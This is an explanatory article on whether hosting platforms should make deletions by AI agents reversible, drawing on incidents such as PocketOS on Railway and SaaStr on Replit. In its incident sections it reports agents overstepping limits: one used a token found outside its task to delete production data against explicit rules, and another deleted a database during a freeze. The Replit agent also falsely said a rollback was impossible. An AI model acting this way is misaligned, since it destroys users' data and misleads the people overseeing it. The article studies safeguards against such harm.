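# Should platforms operated by AI agents have to make deletions reversible?

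## What it means to make a deletion reversible

A deletion is reversible if somebody can still bring the data back after the platform has acted on the request. A platform can destroy the data at once, or it can hide the data and keep it for a while, as an email account does with its trash folder. The same choice arises on a larger scale for businesses, which keep customer records, documents and websites on platforms that other companies run, such as cloud hosts, database services and file stores. How long the data can be recovered, and by whom, varies a good deal between products.

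People used to make most of these requests, directly or through scripts, but AI agents now make many of them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, commands or programming interfaces without a person performing each step. According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), agents created 0.1% of the databases on Neon, a hosted database service that Databricks owns, in October 2023, and 80% two years later. These figures cover a single product, and many of the databases may be disposable test copies. But agents that set up databases as they work also routinely delete them.

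### From instruction to deletion

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents built on language models as acting mostly by issuing commands to tools. A common tool is an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. To use an API, the agent needs a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that works like a password for software. The platform checks that the token is valid and that it permits the requested action, then carries out the request.

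Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes how the cloud host Railway handled mutations, which are requests that change something: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". Automated build and deployment scripts had relied on this for years. When an agent used a token it had found on the user's machine to delete a Railway customer's production data, Railway ran that request the same way.

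A person deleting through a website has to go through more steps than a program does. *Deleting a DB instance*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes both methods for RDS, its managed database service. On the website, the user selects the database, chooses Delete, decides what to do about backups and types "delete me" into a box. A program sends a single request with the database's name and a choice about whether to take a last copy, with no separate confirmation step. AWS also offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. It is on by default for databases created through the website, but a program with permission to change the database's settings can turn it off with one more request.

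### One request under four designs

Suppose a small online shop keeps its orders in a hosted database. An agent mistakes the database for part of an old test system and asks the platform to delete it. How much the shop can recover depends on how the platform handles the request.

The harshest design is immediate permanent deletion, where the platform removes the data and keeps nothing from which to restore it. The shop then has only whatever copies it stored elsewhere. Some real products come close to this design without fully matching it. AWS advises customers who delete a database by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery may be possible for up to six days. The deletion isn't permanent while support staff can still recover the data, but the shop can't recover it alone and has no guarantee that they will succeed.

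Soft deletion works like a trash folder. The platform marks the data as deleted, hides it, and keeps it for a set time called the recovery period, which vendors also call a grace period or retention window. Google Cloud's file storage uses soft deletion by default, with a recovery period of seven days. During that week, customers can list or restore a deleted file, but nobody can read or change it. After that, Google deletes it permanently. With soft deletion, the shop would get back everything it had at 14:00 if someone with permission to restore the data acted within the recovery period.

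Snapshot restore rebuilds the database from a snapshot, a copy of its state at one moment, so orders that arrived after that moment are lost. It works only if the snapshot survives the deletion. On RDS, snapshots that the customer made manually do survive. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, RDS deletes its automatic backups along with the database, and nobody can recover them, unless the deletion request includes an instruction to keep them. Taking a final snapshot is also optional. An agent that deletes a database by mistake therefore also decides, in the same request, how much of the data the shop can recover.

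Point-in-time recovery adds a log to snapshots so that an operator can restore a database to a moment between them. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log, as PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains. An operator can load an older copy and replay the log until just before the damage, because PostgreSQL can reach a consistent state without replaying the whole log. RDS customers can keep automated backups for up to 35 days and, according to AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS*, restore to any second in that period except roughly the last five minutes. The restore creates a new database and leaves the existing one unchanged. This protects well against a bad command inside a database, but helps much less when an agent deletes the whole database and the automated backups are deleted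 with it.

Engineers judge a restore by how much recent data it loses (its recovery point) and how long it takes (its recovery time). The US standards agency NIST defines both as objectives that an organization sets in advance. The recovery point objective is the point before a disruption to which the organization must be able to recover its data, and the recovery time objective is the longest that a system can stay unavailable before the harm becomes unacceptable.

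Suppose the shop takes 30 orders an hour around the clock, its last snapshot dates from 02:00, and the deletion happens at 14:00. If the backups survived, restoring that snapshot loses twelve hours of data, or 360 orders. If the platform also saves the log every five minutes, as AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS* describes, and last did so at 13:56, the loss shrinks to four minutes of data, or two orders. Soft deletion loses none. Recovery time is measured separately from data loss. If someone starts the restore at 14:30 and it finishes at 16:00, the recovery time is 90 minutes and the shop has been closed for two hours.

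### Preventing, undoing and compensating

All four designs deal with a deletion after it has happened, while other safeguards aim to prevent it. The simplest is a token with narrower access. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project, and the agent in the Railway case held one for the whole account. A narrower token limits what an agent can damage, but it does not help much when the agent's task includes deleting things, because an agent that may remove test databases can pick the wrong one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' actions by how far someone can reverse their effects, makes the general point that permission to use a tool does not show whether a mistake with it can be undone.

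Human approval is the other common safeguard, but it takes up the user's attention. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent faced no attack, their approval rule would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. These were benchmark tasks, so the rate in an office could be quite different. Still, someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day is likely to stop reading them. Interface designers debated a similar problem long before AI agents. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Aza Raskin blamed warnings for lost work and argued that users deleting their own work always need undo instead. Reviewing an agent's request is different from deleting one's own file, but the temptation to click through is much the same.

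Prevention still matters when a deletion can be undone, because a restore takes time, may lose data and depends on somebody noticing the deletion. In *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly wants builders of agents to ask whether they can limit the reach of each damaging action and whether anyone can undo it.

Where nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the harm. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, gives the example of a traveler who cancels a flight and, under the airline's rules, may get back only part of the fare. The refund roughly compensates the traveler but doesn't restore their original position. Similarly, if the shop's orders are gone for good, it can refund the customers it manages to identify. Microsoft also notes that compensation can itself fail and that designers have to work it out separately for each application.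 The need for separate designs affects what anyone can reasonably ask of a platform, because a database host can restore a deleted database without knowing what is in it but doesn't know what the shop owes a customer whose order was deleted.

Writers on AI agents disagree about whether deletion is reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists the deletion of account archives among irreversible actions, alongside completed financial settlements. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses creating and deleting a file as its example of a reversible pair. It defines an action *a* as reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the outside world as it was. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if the platform, or someone else, kept the contents. A delete command that is harmless on one service can therefore be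 ruinous on another.

Keeping the data is still not quite enough. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The party that acted already has the power to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Soft deletion meets the first condition. The second depends on permissions, and a recovery by AWS's support staff would not meet it. The third applies to deleted data as well as leaked secrets. For example, a hotel guest who finds no trace of their booking may book elsewhere before the hotel restores its database, leaving the room empty even though the records are fully restored.

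### What a requirement would have to settle

A requirement to make deletions reversible could take several forms. A law would bind every platform it covers, whether or not customers cared, and a regulator or court could enforce it. A procurement condition would bind only platforms that want a particular buyer's business, though a government or a large bank can influence the wider market this way. A technical standard would define adequate recovery, but platforms would have to meet it only if a law, contract or auditor required them to. The weakest form is a product default, which a vendor chooses and can drop. Much of the existing protection is a product default, so evidence that recovery periods work does not by itself show that they need to be mandatory.

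A definition of "reversible" needs to specify how long a deletion can be undone. Railway keeps deleted volumes (its units of storage) for 48 hours, Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and Microsoft Azure keeps deleted backups for at least 14 days. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour period ends on Sunday evening, before most offices have noticed the deletion.

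A rule must also specify which deletions it covers. Google's soft deletion covers files that a program overwrites as well as those it deletes, but it cannot restore them if a customer deletes the entire project containing them. Protection can also depend on how the request arrives. Until the week of its customer's accident, Railway gave deletions on its website a 48-hour recovery period and deletions through its API none, according to Abdelwahab; it has since given both 48 hours. Some Azure regions still have a similar gap, because Microsoft lets customers there use older versions of its API to switch soft deletion off and delete backups at once. A rule that covered only websites would therefore miss most of what agents do. Limiting the rule to agents would be difficult too, because Railway's API treated the agent's request like any script's, and a platform that cannot tell the two apart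 would have to protect every deletion or none.

Making a deletion reversible also involves deciding who may restore what was deleted. Waghmare and Sufi's second condition favors whoever made the deletion, which in these cases is the agent. Vanlightly doubts this is wise, since an agent that has lost track of the real state of a system may do more damage while trying to repair it. A requirement could instead give the account's owner the right to restore, through a credential the agent does not hold.

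Finally, a recovery period "by default" leaves open whether customers may refuse it. Google allows them to set the period to zero, and some have good reason to. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned the feature off because it already kept backups for seven days and Google charges for storing deleted data. Microsoft does not let Azure Backup customers opt out in regions with full enforcement. For its service that stores encryption keys, customers cannot disable soft deletion once it is on, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview*, but a further setting that stops anyone from permanently deleting a key early is optional. It also matters whose credentials can be used to opt out. An agent with permission to change a storage bucket's settings on Google Cloud could set the recovery period to zero, wait about 30 seconds for the change to take effect,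 and permanently delete the files.

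## Three positions on requiring a recovery period

Most people who write about agents deleting data favor recovery periods, but they disagree about whether platforms should have to offer them. One camp would require a recovery period for every deletion. Another would leave the choice to vendors and their customers and focus on preventing bad deletions. A third would vary the protection with the stakes. Few writers belong entirely to one camp, and several make arguments that another camp can use.

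Much of the debate concerns PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS was a Railway customer when an agent deleted its production data in April 2026.

### Require it for every deletion

The writers closest to this position do not call for a law that binds every platform, so the case for such a law is reconstructed from their arguments for weaker measures.

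The argument begins with speed. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, so someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to stop it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, says more generally that agents act so fast that it is hard for overseers to catch an unauthorized action before it does harm. Abdelwahab, at Railway, also noticed that a person who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

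Instructions and approvals can fail too. Crane says that PocketOS's project and Cursor, the coding tool it was using, both had rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands on its own initiative. Cursor also asks a person to approve each action that an agent takes through an outside service until the user puts that service on an allowlist, according to *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software going wrong. People who allowlist a service can go a long time without an accident, so they have little reason to turn the approvals back on.

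A deletion that nobody stops can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. In *NaSh*, a design for a command line that takes instructions in plain English, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) argue that people notice an agent's mistakes later than their own because they are further from the details of what it ran. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete all log files in a folder called /logs may not have thought about whether that includes subfolders or hidden files, and finds out how the agent read the request only by inspecting the results. Gyawali and colleagues therefore want users to be able to delay making changes permanent for as long as possible. Their design keeps the old version of every file a command changes and deletes the oldest versions only when disk space runs short.

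The next step in the argument is that platforms can provide an undo more easily than customers can. As Vanlightly points out, people can repair some losses only if they put the means in place beforehand. If that job falls to customers, thousands of small firms each have to learn how their host handles deletion, arrange copies somewhere else and test them. The host already has the data and only needs to wait before destroying it. After the PocketOS accident, Railway needed only days to give its API the recovery period that its website already had, though a platform starting from nothing would have more to build. Even some people who blamed PocketOS thought a short delay was worth having. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that users delete things by mistake however many warnings they see, and that keeping the data for another five hours or so costs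 very little.

Railway has made this a general principle. Abdelwahab describes its philosophy as "every action is undo-able", and it tries to put as many steps as possible between a single click and an irreversible result. But its API did not follow this principle until the week of the accident, which is one reason to want more than a vendor's promise.

Gyawali and colleagues have a more technical proposal, which they present as speculation about a future in which agents make a large share of all API requests. For each request that a service accepts, its developers would also write an "undo stub", a matching routine that reverses the action. The service would answer each request with an "undo context", which tells the caller how to start the undo and when the chance expires. A service that relies on other services would combine their undo contexts and pass on the earliest deadline. Suppose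 an agent asks a hosting company to remove a website, and the company deletes a database that stays recoverable for seven days and a set of files that stays recoverable for 48 hours. The deadline for undoing the whole removal is the smaller of the two:

*d* = min(7 days, 48 hours) = 48 hours

If the file store kept nothing, *d* would be zero, however long the database service's recovery period was. This is a reason to want every service in the chain to take part, though Gyawali and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They expect exceptions. Some requests would be reversible only for a limited time, some cloud services could reverse an action but not refund the payment, and some actions could not be undone.

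Chan and colleagues come closest to asking for government action. They propose "rollback infrastructure", which includes systems for voiding or reversing an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Such infrastructure would help when an agent malfunctions or is hijacked by an attacker, and it could also make deals between strangers' agents safer. For example, two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal will be voided if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

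Chan and colleagues expect resistance from those who would have to carry out rollbacks. An online merchant would find it harder to predict demand if customers' agents could reverse their orders, and someone would have to check each rollback request. They write that governments could encourage rollbacks if the advantages outweigh these drawbacks. As a precedent, they cite the US law that lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

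Encouragement is much weaker than a mandate, and the precedent only partly fits. A cardholder disputes a charge that a thief made, but PocketOS's agent used a valid token from the company's own files, so a mandate would protect customers from their own tools as well as from criminals. Chan and colleagues also observe that rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, unlike a messaging protocol, which works only if both sides use it. If a shop's database host offers an undo, the shop benefits whatever other hosts do. That weakens the usual argument for requiring everyone to follow one standard, except where a single request spreads across several services, as in the website example.

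The better argument for requiring a recovery period is that many customers do not know enough to choose well. One Hacker News commenter suspects that people scan a host's marketing for the words "automatic backups" and assume the problem is taken care of. Abdelwahab says that many of Railway's users now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers it originally served. When an agent sets up a database by itself, nobody may have compared deletion policies. Customers who do not know their data is unprotected will not pay more for a host that protects it, so competition alone may not produce recovery periods where people most need them.

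### Leave it to customers and vendors

The people on this side are mostly working engineers. Many commenters on Hacker News blamed PocketOS for giving an agent access to production data and not keeping proper backups. They criticized Crane for blaming his suppliers and said the remedies he asked for would not work, but few objected to recovery periods themselves.

Crane's main complaint was that Railway's API deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Several commenters thought a confirmation would have been useless because the agent would have given it, even if that meant looking up and sending a second request. "It's a privilege issue, not an execution issue", one wrote. Another had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a one-time code, which the caller must send back to proceed. That may help when an agent has misunderstood what it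 is about to delete, but not when it intends to delete it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message.

None of this is an argument against recovery periods, because data deleted by an agent that agrees to every prompt can still be recovered unless the agent's token also allows permanent deletion. The engineers' stronger claim is that narrow credentials prevent more harm than an undo can repair. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* advises companies to limit tokens by environment, so that an agent working on a test system cannot touch the production system, and by action, so that an everyday token cannot delete anything. A token that can only change a website's domain name cannot be used to delete, copy or corrupt the customer database, while a recovery period would help only with deletion.

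But customers can use narrow credentials only if the platform offers them. PocketOS had created its token to manage domain names, and Crane says he had no idea that it could also delete data. *Empty Pockets* reports a test of Railway's token system in which even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing production domain settings could also delete production data. The Daily WTF still argues that PocketOS should have kept the token somewhere safe. But a customer could not have narrowed the token's permissions alone, so the case for narrow credentials is partly a case for a different requirement on platforms. Crane's own list of minimum standards includes tokens that customers can restrict, backups stored apart from the data, published commitments on recovery, and safeguards that do not depend on the agent obeying instructions. He complains that Railway's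 API had no cooldown for destructive operations, but his list does not include a recovery period.

The other main remedy is an independent backup. Commenters repeatedly cited the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere. SecureWorld recommends using a separate account or even a separate vendor. An independent backup can protect against many problems that a platform's recovery period cannot, including the platform going out of business or losing its own copies. It also protects customers who notice the damage months later, if they keep old copies for that long. However, customers have to set it up before anything goes wrong. The PocketOS case also weakens the argument for relying on this remedy, because the company's most recent backup of its own was three months old. According to SecureWorld, the company survived because Railway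 had kept a copy that the agent could not reach.

Opponents of a requirement can also argue that customers know their data better than the platform does. A developer may create dozens of test databases a day and want them gone at once. One commenter on Hacker News proposed that software should physically prevent anyone from deleting backups for a set number of days. Another replied that this sounds good but causes a lot of problems. Would the host store the unwanted backups for free, or charge customers for data they had tried to delete? And could a company answer a demand under copyright or data-protection law by saying that its database host refuses to delete the data? A different commenter complained that companies already hide his data when he asks them to delete it under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and a recovery period would delay the deletion that people like him request.

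Markets sometimes correct these problems without a rule. A commenter recalled that Microsoft's Azure SQL Database also used to delete backups along with the database, until enough companies complained. Railway changed its API within days. In both cases, though, the vendor acted only after customers had lost data or feared they had.

#### An undo that few people used

In May 2026, the developers of Hermes Agent, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, turned off its undo feature by default. When the feature is on, Hermes can take a checkpoint, a snapshot of a project's files, before it edits a file or runs a destructive command. The user can then restore the snapshot by typing /rollback. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the official documentation, gives two reasons for the change: most users never use the command, and the stored copies take up significant space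 over time.

The developer teknium1 (2026), in *feat(checkpoints): v2 single-store rewrite with real pruning + disk guardrails*, reported that checkpoints on one busy machine took up 847 MB across 47 separate stores, most of it duplicated data. Hermes kept a full store for every folder it worked in, and the routine that should have deleted old checkpoints did nothing. The same update fixed both faults and set a default limit of 500 MB, but the developers still turned checkpoints off by default. teknium1 objected that the feature had been taking up disk space for users who had never chosen it.

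Low use is weak evidence against an undo feature, since fire insurance is worth having even though most people never make a claim. Neither the documentation nor the update gives figures for how many users rolled back or how much work it saved them. Users can rarely predict when an agent will delete the wrong file, so it is hard to follow Nous Research's advice to enable checkpoints only when they are needed. Still, these developers work closely with agents and know how they fail, and they did not think the protection was worth its drawbacks as a default. A legal requirement would overrule that kind of judgment for every product it covered.

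#### Would an undo make people careless?

Chan and colleagues raise another objection to their own proposal, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. If rollbacks were readily available, developers would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users would have less reason to watch them.

Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost an online shop $20,000 if the data couldn't be recovered, but $500 if the shop could restore it the same day. Checking the agent's requests costs $100 a month in staff time and cuts the monthly chance of a mistaken deletion from 2% to 1%. If deletions are permanent, the checks save 1% of $20,000, or $200 a month, so they are worth the money. If deletions are reversible, the checks save 1% of $500, or $5 a month, so a sensible owner stops doing them. Mistaken deletions then become twice as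 common, but the shop's expected monthly cost is still lower, at $10 (2% of $500) instead of $300 (the checks plus 1% of $20,000).

So some carelessness is a reasonable response to a safer system. It becomes a problem if other people bear the losses, or if the checks users skip would also have caught mistakes that an undo cannot repair, such as an email to the wrong customer. Chan and colleagues worry that whoever operates the rollback system would have to pay for users' poor oversight. They suggest borrowing from insurance, so that users could roll back an action only if they paid a premium, a deductible or a share of the cost. They also ask whether access could depend on how reliable the agent is. Either condition would give users a reason to be careful, but it would also leave some of them without an undo, and the firms that didn't pay the premium might well be the ones with no backups.

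The evidence that people would behave this way is thin. Chan and colleagues present it as a possibility, without measurements. A Hacker News commenter says that many people are happy to let language models change their code freely because they can restore it from backups, which is plausible but only an impression. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, expects similar behavior and counts it as a benefit. Miclchen argues that people now give agents less access than would be useful because they fear irreversible mistakes, and would let agents do more if they could review or reverse their actions.

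### Match the protection to the stakes

The third camp objects to treating all deletions alike. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent is, along with its access to sensitive data and how much it decides for itself. An agent that schedules a meeting at the wrong time can reschedule it, but a change that leads to a contract or a sale may be hard to reverse.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, has put this into practice, and IMDA includes it as a case study. Dayos uses an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Before the agent went live, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

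| Share of requests | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Accounting-code updates, repairs to connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
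| 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is appealing because people can focus on the requests where mistakes would do serious harm. Engineers stay out of 60% of requests, so they have more time for the rest and are less likely to approve things without reading them. But IMDA's account gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it whether requests were sorted correctly. Some of the sorting looks debatable. The company lets the agent handle access requests because access can be revoked later, but someone wrongly given access to the payroll for an afternoon can copy it. The agent isn't allowed to handle changes to permissions, which sound rather similar.

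The tiers also govern how much the agent may do alone, not how long anyone must keep deleted data. A rule might extend the same idea to recovery periods by allowing immediate deletion of test databases but requiring 30 days for customer records. One Hacker News commenter suggested something similar, with cooldown periods, finer permissions and deletion protection for certain high-value data.

miclchen proposes a more general version, in which a layer of software between the agent and every outside service sorts each action. Harmless ones, such as reading a file, go through at once. Actions that people could reverse at some cost wait in a queue for review, and irreversible or high-stakes ones need explicit approval. In one example, an agent spends an hour on recruiting and leaves 17 actions in the queue, including email drafts and tentative interviews. miclchen estimates that a person could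 review them in three to five minutes. The agent also tries to delete the file of a candidate who has withdrawn, and the software blocks this until someone approves it. STRATUS, a research system for repairing cloud services that miclchen cites, is stricter. It rejects destructive actions that nobody could recover from, and the agent has to find a reversible alternative or ask a person.

A recovery period lets a deletion take effect immediately, so the agent can carry on with its work. Holding an action for review delays it. An email that the agent drafts at 2 p.m. may not leave until 3 p.m., which is too slow in an emergency. The agent may also assume that it has sent the email and write a follow-up that makes no sense to the recipient.

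However, the two approaches are linked. miclchen puts deletion in the strictest tier when the system keeps no earlier versions, but would replace it with a move to the trash wherever possible. A recovery period therefore lowers a deletion's tier and the amount of human approval it needs, so supporters of tiers have a reason to want recovery periods to be common, even if they would not require them everywhere. miclchen suggests starting with a grant-funded prototype that could lead to an open standard or a company, and does not call for a law. miclchen argues against waiting for the platforms partly because they have historically been slow to build safety features before anyone demands them.

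The biggest difficulty is deciding what belongs in which tier. Dayos sorted its requests by type before the agent saw them, but nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credentials problem and deleted a storage volume to fix it. A system that graded the task would have rated it as low risk. Grading the API request would have worked better, if the platform knew what the volume contained. But commenters who read Crane's post concluded that the same volume served both staging and production. A rule that allowed immediate deletion of anything marked as staging would have allowed the production data to be deleted too.

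Wrongly treating customer records as disposable is also much worse than wrongly treating a test database as important, because the first may put a customer out of business and the second only wastes some storage. That is a reason to give unlabeled data the longer period and make customers ask for exceptions. A tiered rule written this way would be close to a general requirement with an opt-out, and the argument would then mostly be about who may use the opt-out and for which data.

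### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far the law should protect companies from their own choices. But much of it depends on facts:

- How often do agents delete data that nobody can recover, and in how many of those cases would a copy held by the platform have saved it? If a narrower token would have prevented most of the losses, the engineers' case is stronger.
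- Do recovery periods hold up when software makes the deletion, or can the agent's own token be used to shorten the period or delete the data permanently?
- How long do people take to notice that something is missing? A 48-hour period and a 30-day period are very different requirements if the answer is usually a week.
- Do customers keep backups of their own that work when they need them? The case for leaving the matter to customers depends heavily on this.
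- How much of the harm that agents do comes from deletion, as opposed to leaks, payments and messages, which a recovery period would not reverse?
- Can a platform keep deleted data for a fixed time and still meet its legal duty to erase personal information?
- What does the extra storage cost, and does the bill go to the platform or to the customers who wanted the data gone?
- Would a recovery period help companies that are under attack, or would it give the attacker another copy of the data to steal?
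- Do people supervise agents less when they know they can undo the damage, and does this cause harm that the undo does not repair?
- Can a platform tell valuable data from disposable data well enough to treat them differently?

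## What AI agents have deleted, and what was recovered

### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS case is unusually well documented because the customer and the platform both published accounts within days, and the two accounts agree on the main events. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to get past the credentials problem in PocketOS's staging environment. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, a volumeDelete mutation, with the ID of a volume that held the production database.

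Crane says he alerted Railway publicly on the social network X within ten minutes. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again from its own three-month-old backup, but without anything its customers had entered since. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

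Crane wrote in a post published on Saturday, April 25 that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, so it happened on Friday, April 24. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies April 25 by calling Sunday, April 26 the day after the incident.

On Sunday, after PocketOS had waited about two days, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say it took 30 minutes once the two of them were in touch. It isn't clear why getting in touch took so long, since Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper to his first messages.

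Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Many headlines called this a confession, but Live Science cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

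### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway disagree most about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so the agent destroyed both at once, and he quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that the request triggered a cascade of deletions that made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He also said that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. PocketOS's data apparently came back from these, so Crane was wrong that no recent backup existed, though he had none he could use.

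They also disagree about the cause. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. Crane blamed the design of Railway's API and Cursor's safeguards.

But Railway's staff already knew that the API had no delay. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost production data through the same request. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) explained that a database had failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to remove one with volumeDelete but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. If the customer had used the dashboard, Railway would have queued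 the deletion and emailed a link to restore the volume.

antjanlaban does not mention an agent, so this was probably an ordinary human mistake. The employee's answer is still revealing, because it offered no way to recover the data and did not mention the disaster backups. Perhaps they held no usable copy of that volume. But Crane, whose post drew more than 6.8 million views, got his data back after the chief executive stepped in, while a customer who had made the same API call and asked on the help forum was told no. If recovery depends on a platform's goodwill, customers who can attract attention may do better than those who can't. A required recovery period would give both the same chance.

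### Railway's new policy

Railway's *Changelog #0288* says the company extended the 48-hour recovery period to the API because of the agent's deletion. Abdelwahab adds that Railway began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, so that they would no longer seem to disappear with the volume.

With this policy, PocketOS would almost certainly not have lost the weekend. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so he could have restored the volume on Friday without having to reach anyone at Railway, unless the agent had also used its token to end the recovery period early.

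A later forum thread shows that the protection does not cover data deleted inside an intact volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science-education business. A database command had destroyed the main schema, the structure that holds the tables. docrocket-mad does not say whether an agent ran it. The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. Another participant replied that the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume, whereas here the volume was intact and only its contents were gone. Railway could not reverse individual database commands, so the customer needed a backup and had none. docrocket-mad complained that Railway's post about PocketOS had made its protection sound broader than it was.

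### Deletions on other hosted services

The best-known earlier case happened on Replit, a service for building and hosting software. Replit's agent deleted a production database on July 18, 2025, according to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*. The database belonged to SaaStr, investor Jason Lemkin's company, and held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval.

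When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The platform already had the kind of protection that a reversibility rule would require, but he could easily have believed the agent and never used it. A rule might therefore also require platforms to tell the account's owner directly about a deletion and how to undo it, as Railway's emails did for deletions on its dashboard.

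A case from July 2026 resembles docrocket-mad's more than PocketOS's. A developer connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a live database on the hosting service Supabase and asked it to fix problems with the site on its own. The agent ran Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code that uses it. Prisma's documented way of comparing versions is to wipe and rebuild a scratch copy, called a "shadow" database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

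Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a reset of all 22 tables in a site's database. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma rebuilt the database structure from outdated files that did not include two of the tables, so those two disappeared altogether. The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer within minutes.

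Accounts of the recovery conflict. Antipov wrote on July 30 that backups saved only part of the data, but that the developer could restore most of it from other sources. Adversa AI wrote on August 4 that everything was restored within hours. The developer edited the original post five times during the recovery, so Antipov may have relied on an earlier version. The project was a personal one with little at stake. A recovery period for deleted databases would not have helped, because the database itself still existed. Point-in-time recovery to the minute before the command could have helped.

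Even a successful recovery can take hours. In December 2025, Amazon's internal agent Kiro deleted and recreated a production environment to fix a problem in it, according to Adversa AI's account of reporting by the *Financial Times*. A tool that AWS customers use to track their spending went down in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours while engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and templates. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the outage to an access role with the wrong permissions and says any developer tool, or a person, could have caused it.

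### Deletions on people's own computers

In November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped the whole D: drive of a photographer in Greece. It was trying to clear temporary files from one project folder, but the path to that folder contained spaces and the agent did not put it in quotation marks properly. Windows read only the first part of the path, which was the drive itself. The command also skipped the confirmation and the Recycle Bin. Recovery software found nothing. Like Railway's API, the command bypassed a recovery period that people normally get when they delete files by clicking on them.

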